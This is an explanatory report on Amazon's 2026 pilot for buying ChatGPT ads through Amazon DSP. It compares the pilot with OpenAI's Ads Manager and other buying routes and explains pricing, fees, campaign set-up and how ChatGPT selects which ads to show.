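# Amazon's Pilot for Buying Ads in ChatGPT

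## What Amazon and OpenAI announced

On 10 September 2026, Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The partnership is a pilot, or limited trial, that lets selected advertisers in the United States buy ads in ChatGPT through Amazon DSP, Amazon's software for buying ad space from many sellers. OpenAI had already been selling ads in ChatGPT for seven months under the name ChatGPT Ads.

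Amazon has named one tester, Delta Vacations, which sells holiday packages for the airline Delta. The trade publication Marketing Dive describes Delta Vacations as one of a select group of US brands. As far as the trade coverage shows, Amazon has not said how many other advertisers are in the group, how it chose them, how much they have to spend or when the pilot ends.

Chris Conetta, director of omnichannel supply (ad space) at Amazon DSP, presented the deal as a way to follow the audience. *Amazon Ads gains a ChatGPT ad surface as Delta Vacations tests first* (Rijo, 2026) quotes him calling conversational ads "the fastest growing engagement opportunity for brands". He gave no figure to support this. It may well be true, but ChatGPT Ads only started in February, and almost any new business grows quickly in its first months.

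Katrin Koenig, the president of Delta Vacations, said that travellers expect experiences that feel relevant to them, and that her company could use "deep consumer insights" to shape how and when it appears in ChatGPT. That is a strong claim, because an Amazon spokesperson told Marketing Dive that OpenAI controls all ad delivery decisions. Delta Vacations can presumably influence when its ads appear only through what it and Amazon prepare beforehand. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has explained how the insights get from one company's system to the other's, as the commentator Markus Brinsa points out in *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (2026).

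A travel company is an unsurprising first tester. Rijo notes that the measurement firm Sensor Tower found travel among the fastest-growing categories of ChatGPT advertising over the summer. People also plan holidays by asking questions and comparing options, as they do in a chatbot. Marketing Dive adds that the pilot could appeal to "nonendemic" advertisers, the trade's term for companies that don't normally sell on Amazon.

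### The terms of the pilot

Amazon's staff help the advertiser set up the campaign and adjust it while it runs. OpenAI's system alone controls whether a conversation carries an ad, which ad appears, and where it appears beneath the answer.

The ad industry calls Amazon's part of the arrangement a managed service. In a self-service system, an employee of the advertiser uploads the ads, sets the budget and changes the settings when results are poor. In Amazon's pilot, the advertiser supplies the budget and the material, and Amazon's team does much of that work. A hotel chain that wanted to move money from its beach resorts to its city hotels mid-campaign would ask its contact at Amazon to do it. The chain needs less expertise, but it depends on Amazon for changes it could otherwise make itself.

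Amazon lets advertisers pay per click or per thousand showings. It also offers product feed ads, which are generated automatically from a structured list of an advertiser's products, so a retailer with thousands of items does not have to write an ad for each one. The testers get totals for the campaign, with no data about individual users.

### What a demand-side platform normally does

A demand-side platform (DSP) is software that lets advertisers buy ad space from many websites, apps and broadcasters without dealing with each one separately. In the name, "demand" refers to the advertisers; the sellers are called the "supply" side. An advertiser enters one budget, one set of ads, a description of the audience it wants and a limit on what it will pay.

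On an ordinary web page, the purchase typically starts when someone opens a news article that has an empty ad slot. While the page loads, the publisher's software sends a request that describes the slot and, where the law and the browser allow it, something about the reader. The DSP compares the request with the campaigns it holds, estimates what showing an ad there is worth to each of them, and sends back a bid. The winning bidder's ad then loads with the rest of the article. The exchange takes a fraction of a second. Over millions of these exchanges, the DSP shifts spending towards the pages and audiences that bring results.

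Streaming television ads are sold in much the same way, with a commercial break in place of the slot, although buyer and seller often agree on the price in advance. According to The Keyword, a trade site, advertisers already use these tools to buy display ads, video ads and ads on internet-connected television.

Amazon has signed several such deals with other sellers. Exactly a year before the ChatGPT announcement, Amazon Ads (2025), the company's advertising business, said that users of its DSP would get direct access to Netflix's ad space in eleven countries. Three weeks later, it announced a deal with the audio service Spotify, which opened in nine countries. Amazon Ads (2025) promised to combine its data on what people buy, watch and browse with Spotify's audience of 696 million monthly users, and to provide measurement and attribution (crediting sales to ads).

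The ChatGPT pilot is much narrower. It covers one country and is limited to invited advertisers, with Amazon's staff acting as intermediaries. In the web example, the DSP evaluates each showing as it comes up and decides whether to bid. In ChatGPT, a showing's value depends on the conversation around it, and OpenAI does not pass conversations to advertisers. OpenAI's own system therefore matches ads to conversations, through an auction that weighs relevance as well as price. Brinsa observes that the public materials do not explain how Amazon's instructions for tuning a campaign reach OpenAI's system. The controls that advertisers know from Amazon DSP may not work the same way in ChatGPT.

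### How advertisers count and pay

Four measures come up in almost every discussion of these ads. As a made-up example, suppose an advertiser spends $1,000, ChatGPT shows its ad 40,000 times, and users click on it 200 times.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Impression | One showing of an ad to one user | 40,000 showings are 40,000 impressions, even if some people saw the ad twice |
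| CPM (cost per mille, Latin for thousand) | The price of a thousand impressions | $1,000 ÷ 40 thousand = $25 |
| CPC (cost per click) | The price of one click | $1,000 ÷ 200 = $5 |
| Click-through rate (CTR) | Clicks divided by impressions | 200 ÷ 40,000 = 0.5% |

Any two of the last three figures can be used to calculate the third, which helps when comparing an offer priced per click with one priced per thousand impressions. The cost per click equals the CPM divided by the product of 1,000 and the click-through rate, so $25 ÷ (1,000 × 0.005) gives the same $5.

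The payment method determines whether the advertiser or OpenAI loses out when users ignore the ad. Suppose only 100 people click instead of 200. An advertiser that pays a CPM of $25 still owes $1,000, or $10 a click. An advertiser that pays $5 a click owes only $500, so OpenAI earns half as much for showing the ad the same 40,000 times. Paying by the click is therefore safer for a company that wants visits to its website and doesn't yet know how chatbot users respond to ads, while paying a CPM makes more sense for one that mainly wants people to see its name.

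According to Marketing Dive, the testers' reports cover impressions, clicks, CPM, CPC and cost per result. They don't list click-through rate, but an advertiser can calculate it by dividing clicks by impressions. A "result" is usually whatever the advertiser wanted the user to do, such as make a booking. If the advertiser spends $1,000 and 10 of the 200 clicks lead to bookings, the cost per result is $100. The advertiser can't tell from that figure alone whether those ten people would have booked anyway.

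### What users see, and which users see it

The ads bought through Amazon look like the other ads in ChatGPT. Each is a small block of text and image below the chatbot's answer, labeled as sponsored. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) shows an example in which a sponsored listing for a grocery company's enchilada kit, with its price and cooking time, appears below ChatGPT's tips for a user planning a potluck dinner. The example includes a note that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Users can dismiss an ad, comment on it or ask why they are seeing it.

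When OpenAI began testing ads in February, it limited them to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. It excluded the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans. In September, when the Amazon pilot began, Marketing Dive described the same two plans as the ones with ads. Advertisers therefore can't reach the people and companies that pay the most for ChatGPT. A firm selling software to large businesses would find fewer of its customers there than ChatGPT's total audience might suggest.

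Further limits apply within the Free and Go plans. OpenAI said at the start of the test that it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who its system predicted were under 18. It also ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics, such as health, mental health and politics. Under these February rules, an ad for Delta Vacations could appear beneath a question about a week in Mexico, but should not appear beneath one about whether someone with a heart condition can safely fly there. Users of the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

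### From OpenAI's first plan to the Amazon pilot

OpenAI confirmed on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, after months of speculation and, by Rijo's account, several internal delays during 2025. The company said that ads would help keep the free and cheap versions available to more people. CBS News added, in *OpenAI says it will start testing ads on ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had yet to make a profit, though investors valued it at $500 billion. OpenAI may want ads both to keep those versions available and to improve its finances, since answering free users' questions costs money.

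The test began in the United States on 9 February, 24 days after the announcement. At first it served large advertisers, which paid only by the impression and had to commit at least $200,000. By mid-April that minimum had fallen to $50,000. In late March OpenAI said it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

On 5 May, OpenAI opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool it had been testing for some months, to businesses generally. This was the change that mattered most to smaller companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) that advertisers could now also pay by the click. Both payment methods in the Amazon pilot were therefore already standard for ChatGPT Ads four months before Amazon offered them.

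Amazon bought ads in ChatGPT before it became a reseller of them, advertising its annual Prime Day sale there in June. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas saw one of the ads when he searched for an iPad deal. He told Modern Retail that he thought it was "really just a test" (*Amazon buys ads in ChatGPT to promote Prime Day*, 2026).

By 11 August, ChatGPT Ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 31 August, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT Ads had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annualized revenue run rate (a short period's revenue scaled up to a year) of $1 billion. The same day, it began opening Ads Manager to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Amazon announced its pilot on 10 September for the United States only, so companies that wanted to reach ChatGPT users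 in other countries had to buy ads another way.

Between the first reports, on 10 and 11 September, and early December 2026, neither Amazon nor OpenAI appears to have named a second tester, extended the pilot to another country or published any results. Koenig's statement dates from the first day and describes what Delta Vacations hoped to do, so it isn't evidence that the ads worked. Three months is long enough to count clicks and at least some bookings, so the companies involved probably have those numbers, but advertisers outside the pilot don't.

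## Choosing between Amazon and the other ways to buy

Companies outside Amazon's pilot can still advertise in ChatGPT. OpenAI sells the same ad space through its self-service tool, Ads Manager, and through advertising agencies, technology companies and retailers. Even advertisers Amazon has invited may do better with one of these.

### The routes into ChatGPT

Advertisers who use Ads Manager do the work themselves. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), they register, add payment details, set a budget and bids, upload the ads and watch the results. PPC Land (2026) adds that they write context hints, plain-language descriptions of the conversations an ad suits, and that OpenAI verifies each business before giving it full access. Larger advertisers can also ask OpenAI's sales staff for help.

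Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP own many of the world's large advertising agencies. A company that already pays one of those agencies to plan its television and search ads can add ChatGPT to the plan. The company no longer handles the settings itself, but the agency is responsible for comparing ChatGPT with the rest of its advertising. According to PPC Land, an agency needs a separate Ads Manager account for each advertiser, so a client should agree in advance who keeps the account if it changes agency.

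OpenAI's technology partners in May were Criteo, Adobe, Kargo, Pacvue and StackAdapt. Companies already use their software to run ads elsewhere. Criteo joined first, in March, and had about 17,000 advertisers as clients. *Adform gains ChatGPT Ads access for clients as OpenAI enters Europe* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Adform, a company founded in Copenhagen, joined in September to serve European advertisers. OpenAI has since added Magnite and PubMatic, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The partners' customers set spending limits, place bids and upload ads, and OpenAI decides where the ads go.

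Amazon's pilot divides the work the same way. Amazon is in effect another technology partner, though a much larger one, and its own staff operate the software for the advertiser.

Marketing Dive reports that OpenAI had earlier made deals with the retail media networks of Target and Albertsons, two US retail chains. A retail media network is a retailer's advertising business, which typically uses customers' purchase records to sell ads to the brands the retailer stocks. The terms of both deals are largely unknown.

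| Route | Who may use it | Minimum spend | Who does the work | What the advertiser controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's managed service | US advertisers that Amazon selects | Undisclosed for the pilot | Amazon's staff | Its budget and material; it asks Amazon for changes |
| Ads Manager | Businesses that OpenAI has verified | None | The advertiser | Budget, bids, context hints and ads, all directly |
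| Agency groups | Their clients | Depends on the agency | The agency | The overall plan; the agency changes the settings |
| Technology partners | Their customers | Depends on the partner | The advertiser, the partner's staff or both | Budget, bids and ads, through the partner's software |
| Target and Albertsons | Probably brands they stock | No public figure | Probably the retailer's ad team | No public details |

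Even in Ads Manager, an advertiser may not have final control over its own ad. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes a feature from October that allows OpenAI to reword headlines, resize images, translate text and adjust the link. This could be a problem for a bank or an airline whose lawyers have approved exact wording. Such a company should find out whether it can refuse the changes, whichever way it buys.

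### How entry became cheaper

According to Rijo, advertisers had to commit $200,000 to $250,000 and pay a CPM of $60 when the ads started on 9 February. PPC Land notes that people compared this price to the price of ads in NFL broadcasts, and that Meta's CPMs are often below $20. At $60, a budget of $200,000 buys about 3.3 million impressions. Few companies can spend that much on an experiment, and those that did had no standard tool for tracking whether people who clicked then bought anything.

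On 10 April OpenAI cut the minimum commitment to $50,000 and gave some advertisers early access to Ads Manager. About a week later, CPMs as low as $25 were reported, at which $50,000 buys 2 million impressions. In two months the minimum had fallen by at least three quarters, and the price per impression by as much as 58%.

Advertisers could not simply choose the lowest price, though. After a StackAdapt sales presentation leaked, an OpenAI spokesperson said that lower CPMs were possible in some cases but that advertisers were "not able to select a $15 CPM", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad strategy comes into focus in leaked StackAdapt pitch deck*. In May, the old $60 price was still the default maximum bid in Ads Manager for campaigns that pay by the impression. The auction usually charges less than the maximum bid, but an advertiser that keeps the default has agreed to pay up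 to $60.

OpenAI removed the $50,000 minimum when it opened Ads Manager to US businesses on 5 May, its head of monetization, Asad Awan, told Axios and other outlets. OpenAI recommended a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 for its new pay-per-click option. A company could now try the ads for a few hundred dollars.

PPC Land reported more than 600 advertisers when Ads Manager opened. The number reached 20,000 by late August and more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI was also adding countries throughout this period, so the lower threshold explains only part of the growth. With so many more bidders, prices may have risen again in some categories, so April's $25 may not be a reliable guide for planning a campaign now.

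### What Amazon charges

Amazon has not disclosed the pilot's fees, and its usual terms are only a rough guide. According to Amazon Ads' *Amazon DSP*, the managed service typically requires a minimum spend of $50,000, which can vary by country. OpenAI dropped a $50,000 minimum for its own tool in May. Amazon may have set a different minimum for the pilot, or none.

According to its pricing guide, Amazon Ads adds a percentage "tech fee" to the media cost (the price of the ad space). The tech fee includes the managed-service fee, and Amazon discloses the percentage when the advertiser sets up a campaign. Amazon's audience data costs extra, charged per thousand impressions. If someone belongs to several of the advertiser's chosen audiences, Amazon charges only for the most expensive one.

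Suppose an advertiser buys 2 million impressions through Amazon at a CPM of $25, for $50,000. A 10% tech fee would add $5,000, and audience data at $2 per thousand impressions would add $4,000 (both rates are invented). The total would be $59,000, which raises the real CPM to $29.50. An advertiser that compared Amazon's $25 CPM with a $25 CPM in Ads Manager would miss the extra $4.50.

Amazon has a reputation for low fees. Writing as head of Amazon DSP, MacLean (2025) says in *Simplicity and scale* that Amazon charges nothing for guaranteed deals on its own sites and services and 1% for those with other publishers. In a guaranteed deal, the buyer commits to a fixed number of impressions at an agreed price. OpenAI sells ChatGPT's ad space by auction, so those rates probably don't apply. Digiday reports that Amazon also discounts its fees for some advertisers that use its system to buy other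 companies' ad space. A tester could reasonably ask whether that discount covers ChatGPT ads.

The product has changed its name, which matters to anyone looking up these terms. On 29 September, less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, Amazon relaunched its advertising business, as MediaPost's *Amazon Reboots Ad Business, Emphasizes Agentic* (2026) reports. Amazon DSP is now part of a larger product called Amazon Ads Agent. The current version of Amazon Ads' *Amazon DSP* says that existing campaigns and prices carry over, including those of the managed service.

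### What Amazon adds

The most certain benefit of buying through Amazon is that it saves labour. In the pilot, Amazon's employees do much of the work of writing the context hints, preparing the ads, watching the spending and changing what isn't working. They may also be good at it. Brinsa writes that Amazon was the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT through the spring and summer, so people at the company have had months of practice with the format, though Amazon hasn't said whether the same people work on the pilot.

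Amazon's data is harder to value. Someone who has just bought suitcases is a good prospect for a travel company, and Amazon knows about the purchase when few other companies do. On an ordinary website, Amazon DSP can use that knowledge to decide how much to bid to show that person an ad. In ChatGPT, OpenAI chooses the ad, and until Amazon explains how its data would affect that choice, an advertiser has little reason to pay extra for the data. Other companies are also working on ways to use customer data in ChatGPT. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) covers a report that LiveRamp, which connects businesses' customer records to advertising systems, will let advertisers use such records for ChatGPT ads.

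The third attraction is a single plan. A company that buys streaming television, audio and display ads through Amazon can add ChatGPT without learning a new system, and the same team can move money between the channels. Amazon's rivals offer this convenience too. Adform's clients can view ChatGPT's results next to those of their other campaigns. StackAdapt goes further and lets advertisers show television and display ads to people who have already seen their ads in ChatGPT. *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company has not explained how it recognises those people. A single plan is therefore a reason to buy ChatGPT ads through whichever system a company already uses, but it gives companies on other systems little reason to move to Amazon.

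Despite these benefits, buying through Amazon adds an intermediary, which has drawbacks beyond the fee. Brinsa warns of an "accountability gap" between the company that runs the campaign and the company that delivers the ads. Suppose a hotel chain's ad rarely appears. The bid may be too low, the context hints may be too vague, or OpenAI's system may rank other ads as more relevant. The chain can ask Amazon, but Amazon doesn't make the delivery decisions and may have to ask OpenAI. The chain wouldn't get a full explanation in Ads Manager either, but it could raise its bid there in the morning and see in the afternoon whether that helped.

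Amazon also has an interest in how the chain divides its budget, because Amazon sells ad space on Prime Video, Twitch and its shopping site. MacLean describes Amazon's role as neutral and says advertisers can exclude Amazon's properties. Even so, an advertiser that lets Amazon's staff advise on the split between ChatGPT and Prime Video should ask for their reasoning.

### Advertisers that sell nothing on Amazon

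Amazon DSP is open to companies that don't sell on Amazon, and the pilot's first named tester is one of them. Insurers and hotel chains don't see what people buy in shops, so Amazon's data can help them predict what someone will need next. A family that starts buying nappies, for example, may soon want life insurance. MacLean says Amazon's tools for combining an advertiser's data with Amazon's give travel and financial companies "the same value and accuracy" as brands that sell in Amazon's store. She was promoting her own product and gave no figures for those industries.

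Companies that don't sell on Amazon may be at less of a disadvantage in the pilot than those that do. A brand that sells on Amazon would normally use Amazon DSP to find out how many people viewed its product page or bought from it for the first time, but Marketing Dive lists neither measure for the pilot. A hotel chain takes bookings on its own website, so it never had Amazon's sales measures.

In early March, The Information reported that OpenAI had held early talks with The Trade Desk before it worked with Amazon, citing three sources with knowledge of the matter. The Trade Desk is a DSP that many large brands use to buy ads across the web and on streaming television. Its shares rose 9% after the report. EMARKETER's *OpenAI could tap The Trade Desk to scale ChatGPT ads* suggested that OpenAI might want to use existing systems instead of building its own.

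No deal with The Trade Desk appears to have followed, and neither side has explained why. For a buyer, the main difference is that The Trade Desk is independent, while Amazon competes with many of the retailers that might advertise through it. The Trade Desk may also cost more. EMARKETER's *The Trade Desk loosens fees as Amazon DSP pressure intensifies* reports that agencies told Digiday its effective fees were often 15% to 20%, though it had begun to negotiate. A retailer that doesn't want Amazon to see its advertising plans can use StackAdapt, Adform or Ads Manager.

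### Three invented advertisers

A tour operator that already spends $2 million a year through Amazon DSP, for example, has its account, contacts and other campaigns at Amazon, so it should ask to join the pilot. It should also ask what the fee is, because it could run the campaign itself in Ads Manager. Suppose it plans to buy $50,000 of ad space and running the campaign would take an employee 40 hours at $60 an hour. Doing it in-house would cost $52,400, compared with $59,000 under the invented Amazon fees above. Amazon's version would have to bring in about 13% more bookings to justify the higher cost. If Amazon didn't charge for audience data, its total would drop to $55,000 and the campaign would need only 5% more bookings, which experienced staff might well achieve.

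The operator could test this by first spending a few thousand dollars through Ads Manager. That would give it a cost per booking to compare with Amazon's results, and some idea of what Amazon's staff are doing. It should avoid running both campaigns for the same holidays in the same weeks, since they might bid against each other. If the operator had no history with Amazon, it would have much less reason to join the pilot, and Ads Manager or its existing agency would be the better place to start.

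A bicycle repair shop with one branch has an easier decision. It is very unlikely to get into the pilot, and $50,000 may be more than it spends on advertising in ten years. Ads Manager has no minimum, and according to OpenAI's *Advertise in ChatGPT*, new advertisers get a $500 credit once they have spent $500. The shop should first check that it can limit its ads to people who live close enough to bring in a bicycle. It should also pay by the click, so that it owes nothing when people ignore the ad.

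At $5 a click, $1,000 of advertising brings 200 visitors to the shop's website. If one in twenty books a repair and each repair earns $60 after costs, the shop makes $600. The credit covers $500 of the advertising, so the shop comes out $100 ahead. Without the credit, it would lose $400. The shop should try the ads while they are half price, but continue only if they would be profitable at full price.

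An owner who has no time to learn another tool has some simpler options. In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that businesses could create ads by describing them to ChatGPT, and that it was connecting its ads to Shopify, which many small online shops use. The advertising company AdRoll started a pilot with expert support in August. MediaPost's *AdRoll Offers Pilot For ChatGPT Advertising* (2026) describes it as open to selected customers, including small businesses.

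A kitchenware brand that makes most of its sales on Amazon may find Amazon's pilot attractive, because Amazon could generate ads from the brand's existing product list and already knows who buys its pans. But the brand could end up paying for an ad beneath an answer that sends the shopper to a competing store. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2026) explains that ChatGPT usually can't recommend individual items from Amazon's store, because Amazon restricts what AI shopping agents may do there. When someone searched in ChatGPT for the best Prime Day deals, the answer linked to Best Buy, Walmart and Williams Sonoma.

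It's also unclear whether an outside brand can link a ChatGPT ad to its Amazon product page. OpenAI checks the pages that ads link to with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. Amazon has blocked several of OpenAI's crawlers, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy*. The blocks don't rule out all ads for Amazon's store, since its own Prime Day ads ran in ChatGPT in June, but it's worth asking Amazon about outside brands' ads before signing anything.

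Amazon's sponsored ads, which appear among the search results in its store, are also a good alternative for the brand. They have no minimum spend or DSP fees, and they reach people who are already shopping for a pan. The brand should keep most of its money there. If Amazon confirms that ChatGPT ads can lead to the brand's product pages on Amazon and that it will report the resulting sales, a small test in the pilot makes sense. If not, the brand could use Ads Manager to send people to its own website, provided it has one that sells pans reasonably well.

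## Preparing a campaign and how OpenAI's system picks the ad

OpenAI publishes step-by-step instructions for setting up a campaign in Ads Manager. Amazon has published very little about how its staff do this in the pilot, so OpenAI's instructions are the best guide to what a tester will probably have to prepare. The examples below use an invented travel company that wants to sell family packages to Mexico for February.

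### Objective, budget and location

In Ads Manager, the company starts by choosing an objective, which determines how it pays and what response the system optimizes for. According to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*, the company can choose Views and pay per thousand impressions, or Clicks and pay per click. It can also choose Conversions, which is meant to produce an action such as a booking but still charges for clicks or impressions. The company can't change the objective of an existing campaign, so switching from Views to Clicks requires a new one, though Ads Manager can clone the old campaign.

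The advertiser then sets a budget, either a total for the whole campaign or a daily average of at least $25 in the United States. With a daily budget of $100, OpenAI may spend up to $200 on one day but no more than $700 from Sunday through Saturday. In a busy week, the $700 could run out by Wednesday. The ads would then stop until Sunday, even though Ads Manager still showed the campaign as active.

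The options for choosing dates may not appear until a new advertiser has published its first campaign, and by then the ads could already be running. A company whose sale starts in January should therefore not publish its first campaign in December just to set the schedule.

The company also chooses where its ads may appear. Besides countries, most campaigns can target states, cities and, in some places, postal codes. The travel company could limit its ads to cities with direct flights to Cancún, and a bicycle repair shop could advertise only in its part of town.

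### Ad groups and context hints

An ad group is a set of ads that share a theme, a bidding method and a list of context hints. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a plumber who uses one group for emergency repairs and another for preventive maintenance. The travel company might use separate groups for families and honeymooners, because they want different hotels and should land on different pages.

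Context hints will be new to most advertisers. The running-shoe example in this table is OpenAI's, and the other is invented.

| Weak hint | Stronger hint |
|---|---|
| "running shoes" | "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K" |
| "Mexico vacations" | "all-inclusive Mexican beach packages for parents flying with small children in winter" |

The stronger hints describe a customer and a situation as well as a product. A parent might ask ChatGPT for somewhere warm in February with a pool and a short flight, without mentioning Mexico or packages. The second travel hint can still help OpenAI's system match the ad to that request.

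Hints can also be too narrow. In July, OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* advised advertisers to describe a real need while allowing for the different ways people express it. A hint that named the hotel, the departure airport, the children's ages and the exact budget might match almost no conversations.

Advertisers can't use hints to keep ads away from anyone. *How to write ChatGPT Ads context hints*, a guide from Lapis, which sells ad-making software, quotes OpenAI as saying that hints "cannot enforce geographic limits, schedules, or exclusions". Writing "not for students" in a hint therefore won't stop students from seeing the ad. Lapis also reports a limit of 2,000 hints per ad group, far more than the travel company needs. OpenAI has not published how much hints count compared with the ad's text and landing page, so the company shouldn't neglect the ad to work on hints.

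### Headline, text, image and landing page

A headline can have up to 50 characters and the text below it up to 100, but OpenAI's *Launch Campaigns* recommends 16 to 24 for the headline and 32 to 48 for the text. The travel company could use "Easy Mexico family trips" (24 characters) and "7 nights, flights and kids' club from $3,400" (44). If the price goes up, the company has to change the ad, because OpenAI prohibits misleading prices.

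OpenAI suggests putting several ads with different selling points in each group. One of the company's ads could lead with the price, another with the direct flight and a third with the kids' club. The system then has more to choose from when a user cares about one of those things.

The picture must be square and no larger than 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. According to PPC Land, OpenAI doesn't want a logo as the main image. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI introduced a format with four to six square images, according to its *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*. The travel company could show the beach, the room, the pool and the kids' club together, but all the images lead to the same page, so someone who clicks on the room can't go straight to its details. The format is still in open beta, so any advertiser can try it, but OpenAI may change it.

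The landing page should show the February packages, since a parent who arrives at the company's homepage has to search again. The page must also be open to OpenAI's crawlers, OAI-AdsBot and OAI-SearchBot. Some travel sites block automated visitors to stop rivals from copying their prices, so the marketing team should ask whoever runs the website whether it blocks these crawlers.

OpenAI is also developing an alternative to the landing page. In August, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described a format in which clicking an ad opens a chat with an AI agent that answers questions for the business. By November, OpenAI's *Campaign setup* help pages included instructions for building such an agent. This could suit holidays, since people usually ask about transfers and cancellation before booking. The company would have to test the agent carefully, because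 a wrong answer about a refund could cost more than the ad.

The same collection has a guide to managing OpenAI's automatic changes to ads, and Lapis says advertisers opt into having their headlines and text reworded.

### Product feeds

A retailer can skip most of this writing by uploading a product feed. It then chooses which products each ad group may use and creates one template. A shoe shop could, for example, limit an ad group to a single brand's shoes under $100. When OpenAI's system shows the ad, it fills the template with a product's name, description, price, picture and link.

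Items in the feed expire after two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds*, so a shop that uploads its file by hand has to upload it again before then to keep advertising them. The shop also has to mark sold-out products as out of stock, or people may click on ads for things they can't buy. New feed campaigns can target only whole countries, which makes them a poor choice for a shop with one branch.

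OpenAI has promoted these ads heavily. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Gains Upload Product Feeds For Ad Creation* (2026) quotes a June email in which OpenAI called them "among the strongest performers" in its test. That may be partly because large retailers with well-known brands are more likely to have a feed ready, and their ads might have done well in any format.

The retail format is awkward for a travel company because the price of a package changes with the date, the airport and the number of travellers. OpenAI's *Product Feeds* mentions a separate hotel feed, which is in limited beta. Amazon offers product feed ads in its pilot but hasn't said whether they work for hotels or packages, so Delta Vacations may be using ordinary ads.

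### The maximum bid

The maximum bid is the most the company will pay for a click. OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 in every industry, so the company should work out its own figure. If it makes $250 on a booking and one click in 50 leads to a booking, a click is worth an average of $250 ÷ 50 = $5, and the company loses money on average if it pays more.

PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (2026) reports that since August, eligible new ad groups have started with an automatic method already selected. The method, called Maximize results, adjusts the bids to get as many clicks or conversions as possible from the budget. It doesn't guarantee any particular cost, according to OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*, so it could spend the company's whole budget on $7 clicks. To keep its $5 limit, the company has to select "Manual: Max bid".

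### What applies to Amazon's pilot

Amazon has confirmed only some of these steps for its own service.

| Step | Ads Manager | Amazon's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and changes | The advertiser's job | Amazon's staff help with both |
| Payment per click or per thousand impressions | Yes | Yes |
| Product feed ads | Yes | Yes |
| Ad groups and context hints | Yes | Presumably, but Amazon hasn't mentioned them |
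| Maximum bids | Yes, or automatic bidding | Presumably |
| Conversion-optimized bidding | Yes, for eligible accounts | Unknown |
| Multi-image ads and business agents | Yes, with some restrictions | Unknown |

These presumptions are based on how OpenAI works with other companies. OpenAI said in May that its agency and technology partners help with budgets, bids and ads, so Amazon's staff probably fill in much the same settings as an Ads Manager user would. A tester should ask them for a copy of the hints and maximum bids, so that it can correct mistakes about its own products and see what Amazon has changed.

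### Whether a conversation can carry an ad

Suppose a user in Chicago asks ChatGPT where to take two small children for a warm week in February on a budget of $4,000. The travel company's ad can compete for the space under the answer only if the user, the conversation and the ad are all eligible.

Logged-in users can see ads only if they are adults on the Free or Go plan and haven't switched ads off. Temporary Chats, which don't use ChatGPT's memory, have no ads, according to OpenAI's user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*. People who aren't logged in can also see ads, a change that PPC Land dates to 23 April. OpenAI says those ads are suitable for all ages.

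Next, the system checks what the conversation is about. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rules out ads in conversations that could embarrass an advertiser, such as those about weapons, gambling, political campaigns or a recent disaster. It also rules them out in personal moments when an ad would be intrusive, such as conversations about grief, serious money trouble or a family member's illness. The Chicago parent's question passes this check. If the same parent wanted a quiet beach because a grandparent had just died, the system should show no ad, even though the question would still be about a holiday.

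The system may still show an ad when a user mentions a difficult subject in passing. It has to judge how central the subject is, so it will sometimes get it wrong. For example, a parent who mentions a child's asthma while asking about hotels might or might not see an ad. Calling a question educational or fictional doesn't necessarily make an ad acceptable.

Since April, OpenAI has also stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations that involve medical, legal or financial advice. A general question about vaccinations for Mexico might now carry an ad, but one about the user's own heart condition still should not. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that OpenAI's February announcement still gave the older, stricter rule. OpenAI published the policy in March and had revised it seven times by late November, so advertisers should check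 the current version before planning a campaign.

Finally, the ad and its landing page must be acceptable. Before an ad runs, OpenAI reviews the business, the ad and the page it links to, mostly with automated systems. Travel is one of the categories it allows, but some travel businesses will still run into trouble:

- A winery tour counts as an alcohol-focused activity, which OpenAI bars. A hotel ad can mention a bar in passing.
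- A casino resort can advertise its rooms and shows if gambling isn't the focus.
- Travel insurance needs OpenAI's approval, because insurance is a restricted financial product.
- A government tourist board can't advertise at all.
- OpenAI bars ads for individual housing rentals. The owner of a single holiday villa would have to ask whether that includes short stays.

OpenAI can also refuse an ad that meets every rule. In September it clarified that it may decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. A travel company with its own AI trip planner, for example, might want to ask early whether this would affect its ads.

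### Which ads are relevant

The system then looks for ads that suit the conversation by comparing what the user is asking and seems to want with each ad's headline, text, landing page and context hints. It also uses the advertiser's targeting choices and, for users who have ads personalization on, some information from outside the current conversation.

The matching doesn't always work well. On 23 July, SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial questions in the United States. About 26% of the responses came with an ad, Search Engine Journal reports. SE Ranking then checked whether each ad matched its own question more closely than a random selection of the others. About 14% of the ads were no closer to their own question than to a random one. The share was 2.6% for questions about pets and 54.2% for those about news and politics.

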